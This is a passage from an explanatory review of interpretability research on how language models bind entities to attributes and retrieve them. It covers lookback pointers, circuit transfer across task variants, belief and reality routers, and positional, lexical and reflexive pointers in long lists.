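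The method finds only features that a researcher has thought to look for. It also needs a head large enough to hold all its features. In small heads trained on an artificial task, the method recovered the right number of dimensions only when all the features fit in the head without overlapping.

Another limit is that Lee and colleagues chose their nine heads for attending to the right box in at least 30 percent of texts. A head can attend to a relevant token without helping to produce the answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found a case of this in Pythia 1B, using texts that say which city each of two people lives in. The five heads that its screen ranked highest gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one. They mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which often receives attention that serves no other purpose.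 Pythia 1B names the right city only 49 percent of the time, so it may do little binding, but the warning applies to any head chosen by its attention alone.

### Heads that can read the lookback's pointer

The lookback experiments approached the question from the other end. Prakash and colleagues had already found the subspace that holds the pointer at the last token of their restaurant stories, and they asked which heads could read it. For each head *i*, they took its query weights, scaled to a standard length, and projected them onto the subspace:

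$$n_i=\big\lVert \widetilde W_Q^{(i)}S\big\rVert_F.$$

The columns of *S* are the directions of the subspace, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A large $n_i$ means the pointer can strongly affect the head's query. They applied the same measure to the value weights and the subspace that holds the answer word.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the heads that align most strongly with either subspace are in later layers. This agrees with the patching results, which also place the answer lookback late in the model. However, the alignment measure is weak evidence about individual heads. It uses only the model's weights, so it shows which heads can read the pointer, not which ones do so in a given story. It also leaves out the key weights, which must read the matching address.

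### Does one circuit serve the whole task?

The faithfulness scores for Llama-7B average over questions about all seven boxes. If the model used one set of heads for the first box and another for the last, a circuit containing both sets could still score 1.00. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that this concern is realistic. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset that was half box lists and half addition problems. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on the additions. Circuits found on one task failed on the other, with scores of 0.12 and −0.17.

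Their faithfulness measure differs from the earlier one. With *m* for the model's preference for the right answer over wrong ones, it is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where *C* is the circuit, *G* the full model and ∅ the model with all its connections disabled. A score of 1 matches the full model, but scores can also be negative or greater than 1. A circuit here consists of the 5 percent of connections between components that contribute most.

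Rai and colleagues then varied the box task by changing the number of pairs, the position of the box being asked about, the punctuation between clauses, and the labels, using colours instead of letters. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on others. Each cell in the table gives the transferred circuit's score, then the score of the circuit found on the tested version itself.

| Found on → tested on | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
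|---|---|---|
| Two pairs → eight pairs | 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 1.06 |
| Eight pairs → two pairs | 0.87 / 0.65 | 1.98 / 1.11 |
| First of eight boxes → last | 0.52 / 0.91 | 0.27 / 0.93 |
| Last of eight boxes → first | 0.79 / 0.97 | 1.22 / 0.80 |
| Commas → full stops | 0.79 / 0.70 | 1.07 / 0.45 |
| Full stops → commas | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 1.10 |
| Letters → colours | 0.73 / 0.83 | – |
| Colours → letters | 0.68 / 0.65 | – |

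The dashes mark a comparison that Rai and colleagues excluded because the score was too unstable. Changing the labels made little difference in Llama. Moving the question from the first box to the last made the most difference in both models. Many transfers worked in only one direction. For example, a circuit from lists with commas also worked on lists with full stops, but a circuit from lists with full stops lost a good part of its score on lists with commas.

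Rai and colleagues compared 101 pairs of versions of the box task across both models and counted a transfer as a failure if the loss was larger than sampling noise would explain. Both circuits transferred in 28 pairs, only one did in 70, and neither did in three. The three pairs where neither transferred all involve the last of eight boxes, paired with the first box in Llama and with the third and fourth in Qwen. The Qwen results fit the idea that models rely on order near the ends of a list and more on the word in the middle. The Llama result needs another explanation, because the first and last boxes are both at an end.

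Rai and colleagues consider it the strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task when neither version's circuit transfers to the other. They also grouped examples by which connections mattered most, without using information about which version each example came from. For the three pairs where neither circuit transferred, 87 to 99 percent of the examples fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50 percent for random groups. For pairs where at least one circuit transferred, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

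The circuits in the failing pairs still share 45 to 48 percent of the connections that appear in either circuit, compared with about 3 percent for random sets of connections. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same dataset share only 58 percent, so much of the difference between the circuits in the failing pairs could come from the search itself.

Different circuits can also use the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every valid explanation of some small networks that compute logical functions. They found that a single network could have several circuits that each reproduced its behaviour without error. Comparing what the heads do would therefore be a better test of whether two circuits share a mechanism than comparing which connections a search selects. If the circuits for the first and the last box both contain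 heads that pass on a position in the list, they may be two versions of one mechanism.

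## How is a character's belief kept apart from what is true?

In a list of boxes, each box contains one object, so the name of the box is enough to find the object. Beliefs complicate this. In the restaurant story the cup contains coffee, but if Bob didn't see Carla fill it, he has no belief about what is inside. A text can also give one object two states at once, as when a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. A model that bound both colours to the cup and recorded nothing else would have no way to select the right one. The model therefore also needs an index that shows whether a state is true or only believed by somebody.

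### The visibility lookback

CausalToM includes stories that end with statements such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers 92 percent of these questions correctly, almost as many as without the statements. Smaller models often do much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, falls from 72 percent without the statements to 31 percent with them.

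Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles statements about who can observe whom with a visibility lookback, which works alongside the lookbacks that find a drink's number and then its word. The model creates a visibility ID for the relation at the sentence that states it. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another goes to later tokens, including those of the question, as a pointer. At those later tokens, the model uses the pointer to find the address and fetch information about the observed character.

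They tested this with pairs of stories that differ in who can see whom. In an original story from the conference slides by Prakash and colleagues, Karen fills a flute with soda, Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. When the question is what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". In the counterfactual story, one character can observe the other. If a patch carries this over, Karen should know about the jar and the answer should become "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched three sets of tokens:

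| Tokens patched | Layers where the answer changes as predicted |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentences | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 on |

Neither of the smaller patches works between layers 24 and 31. A lookback explains this gap. By layer 24 the address and the pointer are in different places, so a patch that changes only one leaves them mismatched, and attention can't fetch the new information. Changing both restores the match. After layer 31 the question's tokens already hold what the lookback fetched, so patching them is enough. If the model instead simply moved the information from the visibility sentences to the question, patching the question should start to work as soon as patching the sentences stops working.

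The gap could also arise if several heads moved the information gradually between layers 24 and 31. Each smaller patch would then change only part of the information, while the combined patch would still succeed because it changes all of it. Ruling this out would require intervening on the queries and keys themselves. The gap does seem robust, however. Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In BigToM's more varied stories, patching the visibility sentence works up to layer 17 and patching the question works after layer 26.

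The example on the slides also doesn't fit the earlier experiments. Its counterfactual question is about Carla's own cup, which contains that story's first drink. According to those experiments, the final colon would then carry a reference to the first drink in the middle layers and the word "tea" in the last ones. Copying it should make the model answer "soda" or "tea" rather than "coffee". Either the patch left out the colon or other pairs in the experiment used a different kind of question. Patching only the visibility sentences avoids this problem.

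### What the lookback fetches

It is less clear what information the model fetches about the observed character. Prakash and colleagues investigated this with attention knockouts, which block attention from one part of a text to another. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to the first one, to the story sentence about the observed character, or to both, then restored it one layer at a time. All three blocks made the expected answer less common.

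Up to about layer 15, accuracy may have dropped only because the characters' ordering IDs could not reach the visibility sentence. But accuracy stayed low in later layers, especially when both earlier sentences were blocked, so the visibility sentence must also collect other information. Prakash and colleagues speculate that this is the observed character's ordering ID, and that the model uses it to find the drink.

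This would fit well with the binding lookback. The pointers for Bob and the cup are 1 and 2, which match neither drink's address. If the visibility lookback supplied Carla's number, 2, the model could look for 2 and 2 instead, which is the address at "coffee".

With only two characters, though, the payload might encode only that Bob knows about both drinks. A third character would separate these possibilities, because Bob could then observe Carla but not the other character. Prakash and colleagues didn't run the interventions on questions about three characters, because none of the three models they tried could answer them consistently.

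### Beliefs, paintings and other discourse spaces

The characters in CausalToM are never wrong about what a container holds, so these stories don't show how a model separates a false belief from the truth. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, published in July 2026, Steele and colleagues studied texts that give one object two different states.

Steele and colleagues use "discourse space" to mean a context, opened by words such as "in the painting" or "Anna believes", in which an entity can have a different state from its real one. They used nine kinds: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypothetical situations, possibilities and reported speech. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats many of these separately because they allow different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all result from one mental operation, which he called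 building a mental space. Steele and colleagues asked which view better describes language models.

A typical text reads, "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green," and then mentions the cup again. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. Probes on Qwen's activations at the last mention of the cup recovered the real colour with 96 percent accuracy and the painted one with 94 percent, so the model keeps both available.

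To find out what the model uses, Steele and colleagues patched subspaces whose directions they chose with a training method called distributed alignment search. In Qwen, patching four directions was enough to control the answer every time. But patching a single random direction changed the answer 58 percent of the time, so only the improvement over random directions is evidence for a mechanism.

They then tested whether directions trained on one kind of space also work on others. Let *x* be the share of answers that change in the new kind of space, *s* the share in the kind used for training, and *r* the share with random directions. The transfer index is

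$$\frac{x-r}{s-r}.$$

For example, if *x* is 0.83, *s* is 1 and *r* is 0.37, the index is 0.46/0.63, or 0.73. An index of 0 means the trained directions do no better than random ones, and 1 means they work as well as they do in their own kind of space.

The average was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon. All three passed the 0.7 threshold that Steele and colleagues had set in advance for a shared mechanism, but the lowest of three runs fell below it for Qwen (0.67) and Falcon (0.66). The results are therefore clear evidence of sharing but more borderline evidence of a *single* mechanism. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. Beliefs did not stand out, and transfer between beliefs and hypothetical situations was no weaker than usual.

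### A value slot and a router

Steele and colleagues explain these results with two components. A value slot, at the token for the state, holds a colour without marking which space the colour belongs to. A router, at the token where the model reads the question, selects the space whose colour the model will output.

The best evidence for this division comes from Steele and colleagues' companion paper on belief and reality. For a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, they trained a set of directions at the colour word to control answers about her belief. The same directions controlled answers about reality 87 to 95 percent as strongly in the three main models. At this token, they had found directions that controlled the colour in answers, but none that separated the belief from the truth.

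The separation appeared at the end of the question. Here they copied part of a vector from a text about someone's belief, which involved a different object and a third colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour, red. If the copied part carried a colour, the model should answer with the third one, but it answered "blue" every time. As with "beer" in the restaurant experiment, the copied part selected a state from the original text rather than bringing one with it.

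The model also seems to use these directions when nobody copies anything into it. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 percent.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief or from reality. The token therefore contains this information, even though the directions that control the answer don't carry it.

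The transfer tests between kinds of spaces are less strict than the third-colour test, because directions that only carried a colour might also pass them. However, Steele and colleagues ran a similar control for paintings, and the copied text's own colour appeared in at most 13 percent of answers.

It is also unclear how literally to take the idea of one router. The routers for belief and reality are separate, and in the main models each has at most 16 percent of the other's effect. Paintings, beliefs and hypothetical situations could still share a router if it only marks that something departs from reality. But the model would then need another way to tell a painting from a belief when a text contains both. The transfer tests contrast only one of these with reality at a time, so they don't settle this.

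Results from combined spaces suggest that models can form several routers. "Alice used to believe" and "Alice believes" share a value slot, with 90 percent transfer between them, but each has its own router, which has no effect on the other. Steele and colleagues found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph and for a painting that somebody believes in. Possibility is an exception, because models given "might believe" often reported the colour from the actual belief, as if the text had not opened a new space.

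### Does the router work like a pointer?

In both the lookback and the router, the model returns to the earlier text when it needs a state instead of carrying a finished answer forward. In a lookback, it looks for an address that includes the character and the container, whereas Steele and colleagues add an index for the space itself, which can be a painting or a past time with no character in it.

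The lookback and the router can be treated as stages of one process. When the model has to infer a belief from what somebody saw, a lookback fills the value slot, and the router later selects it. Swapping which of two painters an observer could see changed the inferred belief in about 99 percent of cases.

The router might be a kind of pointer. If the model marked one colour as Anna's belief and another as reality, the router could supply the matching mark. Steele and colleagues consider this possible but didn't test it.

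Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, came closer to such a test. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice would look for it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responds to whether her belief is out of date. Another group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the location.

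Sahin and colleagues averaged the activations after layer 41 for false beliefs and for true ones, then added the difference to the activations for stories in which Alice's belief was true. The retrieval heads then attended more to the old location than to the current one. Copying only the changed queries of 26 of these heads into an otherwise normal run moved the model's preference in the same direction, by about a third as much. The added difference therefore works partly through queries, as a pointer would. But each story has only two locations, so the difference might just bias the heads towards one of them. They suggest testing stories with three or more locations.

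### Is any of this specific to minds?

Sahin and colleagues also used two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows the truck on Elm Avenue after it has moved. In the other, a copy of a Python list keeps its old contents after the original changes. Largely the same heads responded in these tasks as in the belief task. When the researchers edited 22 heads chosen for their response to beliefs, directions measured on photographs shifted the answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for directions measured on beliefs and 15.6 for those measured on code. Directions from the other tasks had less effect on the code task, at 36 to 39 percent of the effect of directions measured on code.

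These heads thus track whether *any* record is out of date, though other heads may still be specific to beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) reports distinct "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, but a head that matters for beliefs could matter just as much for photographs. Checking this requires comparing the head's role in both kinds of task.

None of this shows that a model can reason about people in general. The CausalToM prompt states when a character forms a belief, and the questions about discourse spaces are only about a colour or another simple property. Neither study tests whether a model can work out what somebody wants, or how a belief combines with a desire to produce an action. A model that succeeds on short, regular stories can also fail on less regular ones. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 test for which Sclar and colleagues searched for difficult stories in which characters come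 and go, talk and move objects. GPT-4o answered 9 percent of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is closely related to the model in the main lookback experiments, answered none correctly.

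## What happens when a text contains many entities?

Many texts name dozens of people and things, and language models differ widely in how many links they can keep apart.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this limit with lists that pair each entity with a one-word task. They lengthened the lists until a model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between its accuracy on a single pair and random guessing. The 29 models' limits ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test could measure. The Pythia models' limits were 3 to 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion, while the newer Qwen2.5-3B reached 24. But in a finer measurement of 11 models with at most 3 billion parameters, doubling the size multiplied the limit by about 1.8.

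In *Mixing Mechanisms* (ICLR 2026), Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models handle long lists of entities by combining order of mention with two other ways of finding the answer.

### Three kinds of pointer

The texts in these experiments consist of up to 20 entity groups. Each group is the two or three items that one clause binds together, such as Ann and pie in "Ann loves pie". The question mentions part of a group and asks for the rest. Shortly before the model retrieves the answer, the vector at the last token contains a pointer to it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three possible contents of this pointer. In the positional mechanism, the pointer contains the group's place in the list. In the lexical mechanism, it contains the word in the question, which leads to the group with that word. In the reflexive mechanism, it contains a direct reference to the answer token.

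In an ordinary text all three lead to the same word, so an experiment has to make them disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with pairs of texts like the following, where each row is one clause about who loves what:

| Place in the list | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
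| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

Researchers copied the vector at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. In the counterfactual, Ann is in second place and the answer is "pie". If the vector holds the place, the patched model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it holds the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it holds a reference to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the vector has no effect on retrieval, the answer should remain "tea".

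Gur-Arieh and colleagues wanted to avoid copying a finished answer, so they looked for the last layer in each model where patching did not yet transfer the counterfactual's answer. This was layer 18 in Gemma-2-2b-it, the small Google model they studied most closely.

### Strong at the ends, weak in the middle

In a list of 20 groups of three items each, the positional mechanism almost completely determined Gemma's answer when the copied position was first or last. It accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers when the copied position was in the middle.

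The 20 percent figure counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the copied position. The positional signal in the middle of a list seems to indicate a neighbourhood rather than a single group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with every number of groups from 3 to 20, and position explained less of the behaviour in the middle as the lists grew. Longer lists also contain more words, so the researchers added filler to the shorter lists to make them all the same length. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups matters more here than the number of words. Classifiers trained on the model's activations also had trouble with the middle. They easily distinguished the first and last groups from the others, but increasingly confused the middle ones as groups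 were added.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found a similar spread in CodeLlama-13B. Their texts list objects in seven boxes and then add a new object to one box. When they erased the signal that the new object was in its box, about 80 percent of the model's errors named an object one place away from the right one. The spread may also depend on the prompt. In a related test with sentences that remove objects, the effect on neighbouring boxes largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B when the prompt included two solved examples, but it remained in Gemma-2-9B.

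Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for their conference talk, that the models' accuracy nevertheless stays above 98 percent as the number of groups grows. The patch makes the pointers conflict, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose counterfactuals in which the positional pointer agreed with the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma consistently gave the answer on which they agreed. An imprecise positional pointer does little harm if another pointer picks out the right group.

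### Finding the weak region without looking for it

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the U shape by sorting their results by position in the list. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May 2026, finds the same shape with a method that doesn't require researchers to know in advance which property of the texts matters.

The researchers took 512 prompts that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answers correctly, each with ten clauses about people filling containers with liquids. For every pair of prompts, they patched the final vector in both directions and connected the pair if both patches led to the answer that the positional mechanism predicts. Then they searched this network for a large set of prompts with at least 98 percent of the possible connections between them. Most prompts in the set they found have questions about the first three clauses or the last one.

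Only 24 percent of all pairs were connected, but both patches have to work to connect a pair, so this figure understates how often a single patch works. If the questions were spread evenly over the ten places, and the positional mechanism always worked for four places and never for the other six, only 16 percent of the pairs would be connected.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which new prompts belong to the well-explained set. A classifier that used only the relevant group's position in the list selected prompts on which 90 percent of patches gave the predicted answer. One that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98 percent. Position therefore doesn't fully determine when the positional account holds, and the activations contain information about the exceptions. The method shows where the positional account fails but doesn't identify what the model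 uses instead.

### Why the answer's place in its clause matters

In the middle of a list, which other pointer helps depends on the answer's position in its clause. In clauses with three items, Gemma relied mainly on the lexical pointer when the answer came last and on the reflexive pointer when it came first. It used both when the answer came second.

The reason is that attention only runs leftward. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can store the name "Tim" but not the reverse, so matching the word in the question works for "What does Tim love?" but not for "Who loves tea?" To find "Tim" by content, the model has to take a longer route:

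1. While reading the clause, the model copies a reference to "Tim" to the position of "tea".
2. When "tea" appears in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and fetches the reference.
3. The reference moves to the last token, where attention uses it to find "Tim" and retrieve the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in Gemma by blocking attention between chosen tokens. For questions whose answer came first in its clause, they blocked attention from the word in the question to the same word in the list and to the token after it. This reduced accuracy to 6 percent when done in layers 8 to 12. For questions like "Which box is the medicine in?", where the answer comes second, they blocked attention from the question's word to all the items in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90 percent. The lexical pointer does not depend on the list because the question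 already contains the word.

The reflexive mechanism's prediction in the main experiment, "pie", is also the right answer to the counterfactual question, so the copied vector might contain the word "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it. To distinguish these possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual answers that don't occur in the original text. For example, if Ann loves cod in the counterfactual, a vector containing the answer itself would make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would leave the model with nothing to retrieve.

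With the patch at the layer just before retrieval, Gemma fell back on the positional mechanism instead of answering with the absent word, and often chose a group near the copied position. The same patch one layer later did make it give the absent word, so the earlier result can't be explained by Gemma avoiding words that aren't in its text. The vector copied at the earlier layer must identify the answer precisely enough for attention to find it, but not yet in a form that the model can output.

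### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how strongly a model will favour each possible answer. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the places of the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. The score of the answer in group *i* is

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

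The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the place $i_P$, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups. The other two terms support only one group each, since the symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every place in the list has its own lexical and reflexive weight. The width of the bell curve also depends on the place:

$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma,$$

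where *n* is the number of groups. The weights and the constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

Invented numbers for the example with Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim can illustrate the effect of the width. The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to places 2, 1 and 3, and their weights are 10, 3 and 1. With a width of 1, the bell curve contributes 2.4 to "ale", 4.0 to "jam", 2.4 to "pie" and 0.5 to "tea". Adding the other two terms gives scores of 5.4, 4.0, 3.4 and 0.5. Converted to probabilities, these give "ale" 72 percent and "jam" 17 percent, so the lexical pointer's choice is the most likely. With the same weights but a width of 0.5, the curve is taller and steeper, and "jam" gets 98 percent. Narrowing the curve is enough to make the positional mechanism dominate, as it does at the ends of a list.

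To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each combination of the three places. With 20 groups this makes 8,000 combinations, and they averaged the model's output probabilities within each one. They fitted the formula on 70 percent of the combinations and kept half of the rest for the final test. The score is a similarity between the predicted and the actual probabilities (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), which is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the results for Gemma on texts about musicians:

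| Formula | Answer first in clause | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position supports one group only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve for position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
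| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The scores for the formulas without a lexical or reflexive term fit the explanation based on leftward attention. Removing the lexical term barely lowers the score when the answer comes first, and removing the reflexive term lowers it only slightly when the answer comes last.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula averages 0.95, while exact position alone, which they call the prevailing view, averages 0.44. That is below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. But the measure heavily penalises predictions that put all the probability on one word. If the model itself gives that word 20 percent, the prediction scores only 0.39, however the model spreads the rest. A uniform guess avoids this penalty because it never puts a high probability on a wrong word. On Qwen2.5-7b-it, exact position scored between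 0.51 and 0.57, about the same as the uniform guess.

A bell curve for position alone is a fairer baseline, since earlier researchers who studied order of mention didn't claim that the signal is perfectly sharp. It scores between 0.69 and 0.84, so position alone explains a good deal. The case for the other two mechanisms depends on the remaining gap, which is still large.

The 0.95 score measures agreement with averages over many texts, so the formula may be worse at predicting what the model does with any particular text. The formula also just adds its terms, although the experiments showed some interaction between the mechanisms. For example, when the lexical pointer led to a group near the positional one, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. Since the score is high, leaving these interactions out of the formula probably reduces its accuracy only slightly on average.

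### Other models, tasks and wordings

The U shape appeared in all nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, had 2 to 72 billion parameters, and were tested on lists of objects in boxes and on the texts about musicians. They relied mainly on position for entities near the beginning and end, and on the other two mechanisms for those in the middle. Among the Qwen models, position became more effective with size, so the balance between the mechanisms may shift in larger models.

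They tested Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it on ten tasks in total, including chemistry experiments, sports events and entries in Python dictionaries. The pattern was the same, and it also held when they varied the wording from clause to clause, so that one object "is stored in" its box and another "ended up in" its own. However, all the texts are lists of similar clauses, and no item appears in more than one group.

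### Is this why models miss facts in the middle of long texts?

Language models often find a fact less reliably in the middle of a long text than near the beginning or end, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) describes the usual test, which hides a single relevant fact among distractors and varies its location. The resulting accuracy curve is U-shaped, like the influence of position in the experiments with 20 groups.

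Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the two may be connected. They inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time, and repeated their patches on Gemma. The mixture of mechanisms hardly changed as the text grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. If the lexical pointer weakens in a long text while the positional one is already imprecise, the model has no good way to find a group in the middle.

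This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The patches show what influences the answer when pointers conflict, but they don't show that a vague positional signal causes wrong answers in ordinary long texts. The losses at 10,000 tokens also cover most of the first half of the list, whereas "lost in the middle" describes lower accuracy in the middle than at either end. The usual test for "lost in the middle" contains only one relevant fact, so it lacks the long series of competing groups that weakened the positional mechanism.

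Ravulapalli and Chadha examined the errors of seven models. In all seven, a pair's position in the list helped to predict whether the model would get it wrong, but recall was best at the start of the list and didn't recover at the end. Wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than expected by chance, whereas a vague positional signal should favour neighbours. They put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last pairs, so their setting isn't directly comparable. Their results are still evidence against explaining every failure in a long list as confusion with a neighbouring group.

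Other research traces the effect to training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that tasks that require recalling information from far back favour the beginning of a text, while tasks weighted towards recent information favour the end. Training on both produced the U shape. This explanation and that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues could both be right, since such training might sharpen the positional signal at the beginning and end. According to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), the Hunyuan-A13B model at first had particular trouble predicting answers located between 30 and 80 percent of the way through long texts, but additional training on long texts substantially reduced the problem.

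Models don't always do worse on items in the middle of a list. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) examined prompts with up to ten instructions and found that models generally followed the middle ones as often as the first and last. This may be because following an instruction doesn't require the model to retrieve one item from among many similar ones. A vague positional signal is therefore most likely to cause errors in texts with many similar groups, and it is a weaker explanation for the loss of a single fact.

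### Do these results refute lookbacks?

The results are consistent with the central idea of the lookback, that the last token first holds a pointer and only later the answer. In all nine models, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a layer at which the last token's vector could redirect the retrieval but did not yet contain the retrieved word. They describe their work as a study of the pointers that a lookback uses. Prakash and colleagues had identified the content of those pointers as ordering IDs, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues revise that claim.

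The restaurant stories couldn't have revealed the other two kinds of pointer, lexical and reflexive. In the experiment that turns "coffee" into "beer", a lexical pointer would leave the answer unchanged, and a reflexive pointer would lead to "tea", which isn't in the original story. The experiment therefore shows that position outweighs the words when there are two groups, but it can't rule out that the vector holds other information too.

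The account of the addresses also needs revising. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the vectors of items in the list and found that these vectors carried all three kinds of information. The model used the reflexive kind earlier (layers 6 to 12 in Gemma) than the positional and lexical kinds (layers 12 to 19). This agrees with Lee and colleagues, who found separate parts for order and for the word in the queries and keys of attention heads.

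A lexical pointer also lets a model retrieve the drink without using its number. If the position of "coffee" stores the name "Carla", a head that searches for "Carla" can return "coffee" directly. Two-step retrieval may therefore be how models use order of mention rather than how they retrieve bound items in general.

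## Can one token hold the bindings of two entities?

In the retrieval mechanisms described so far, the model finds the token that holds the right entity's state and retrieves the state from that token. But attention can copy information to any later token, so the tokens about Bob could also hold what the text said earlier about Alice. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for such copies and tested whether the model uses them.

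### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organised, and is described in four sentences that imply the trait. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B and saved the residual stream vector from layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

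Unlike an ordinary probe, which would learn one trait for each vector, this probe had to predict the trait of every character described so far, from one trait during the first description to eight during the last. Each prompt therefore supplies 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 examples.

The probe contains several linear classifiers, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. Each slot scores all 15 traits with its own weights, so a slot is a set of directions within a token's vector, one for each trait. The probe also has a router for each place in the list, which decides how much to rely on each slot. For the character in place *e* and the vector $\mathbf h_t$ at token *t*, the calculation has three steps:

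$$\boldsymbol\alpha_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}(R_e^{\top}\mathbf h_t),\qquad \mathbf z_{k,t}=W_k^{\top}\mathbf h_t,\qquad \mathbf p_{e,t}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,t,k}\,\mathbf z_{k,t}\Big).$$

The router $R_e$ gives each of the *K* slots a weight α, and each slot's classifier $W_k$ gives every trait a score **z**. The probe adds up the slots' scores, weighted by α. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so **p** contains a probability for each trait.

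For example, suppose Alice is calm, Bob is brave, and the vector comes from Bob's description. With two slots and two traits, the first slot might score calm 0 and brave 4, while the second scores calm 3 and brave 0. If Bob's router weights the slots 0.9 and 0.1, Bob's scores are 0.3 for calm and 3.6 for brave, which makes "brave" 96 percent likely. If Alice's router weights them 0.1 and 0.9, the same vector gives her scores of 2.7 for calm and 0.4 for brave, which makes "calm" 91 percent likely.

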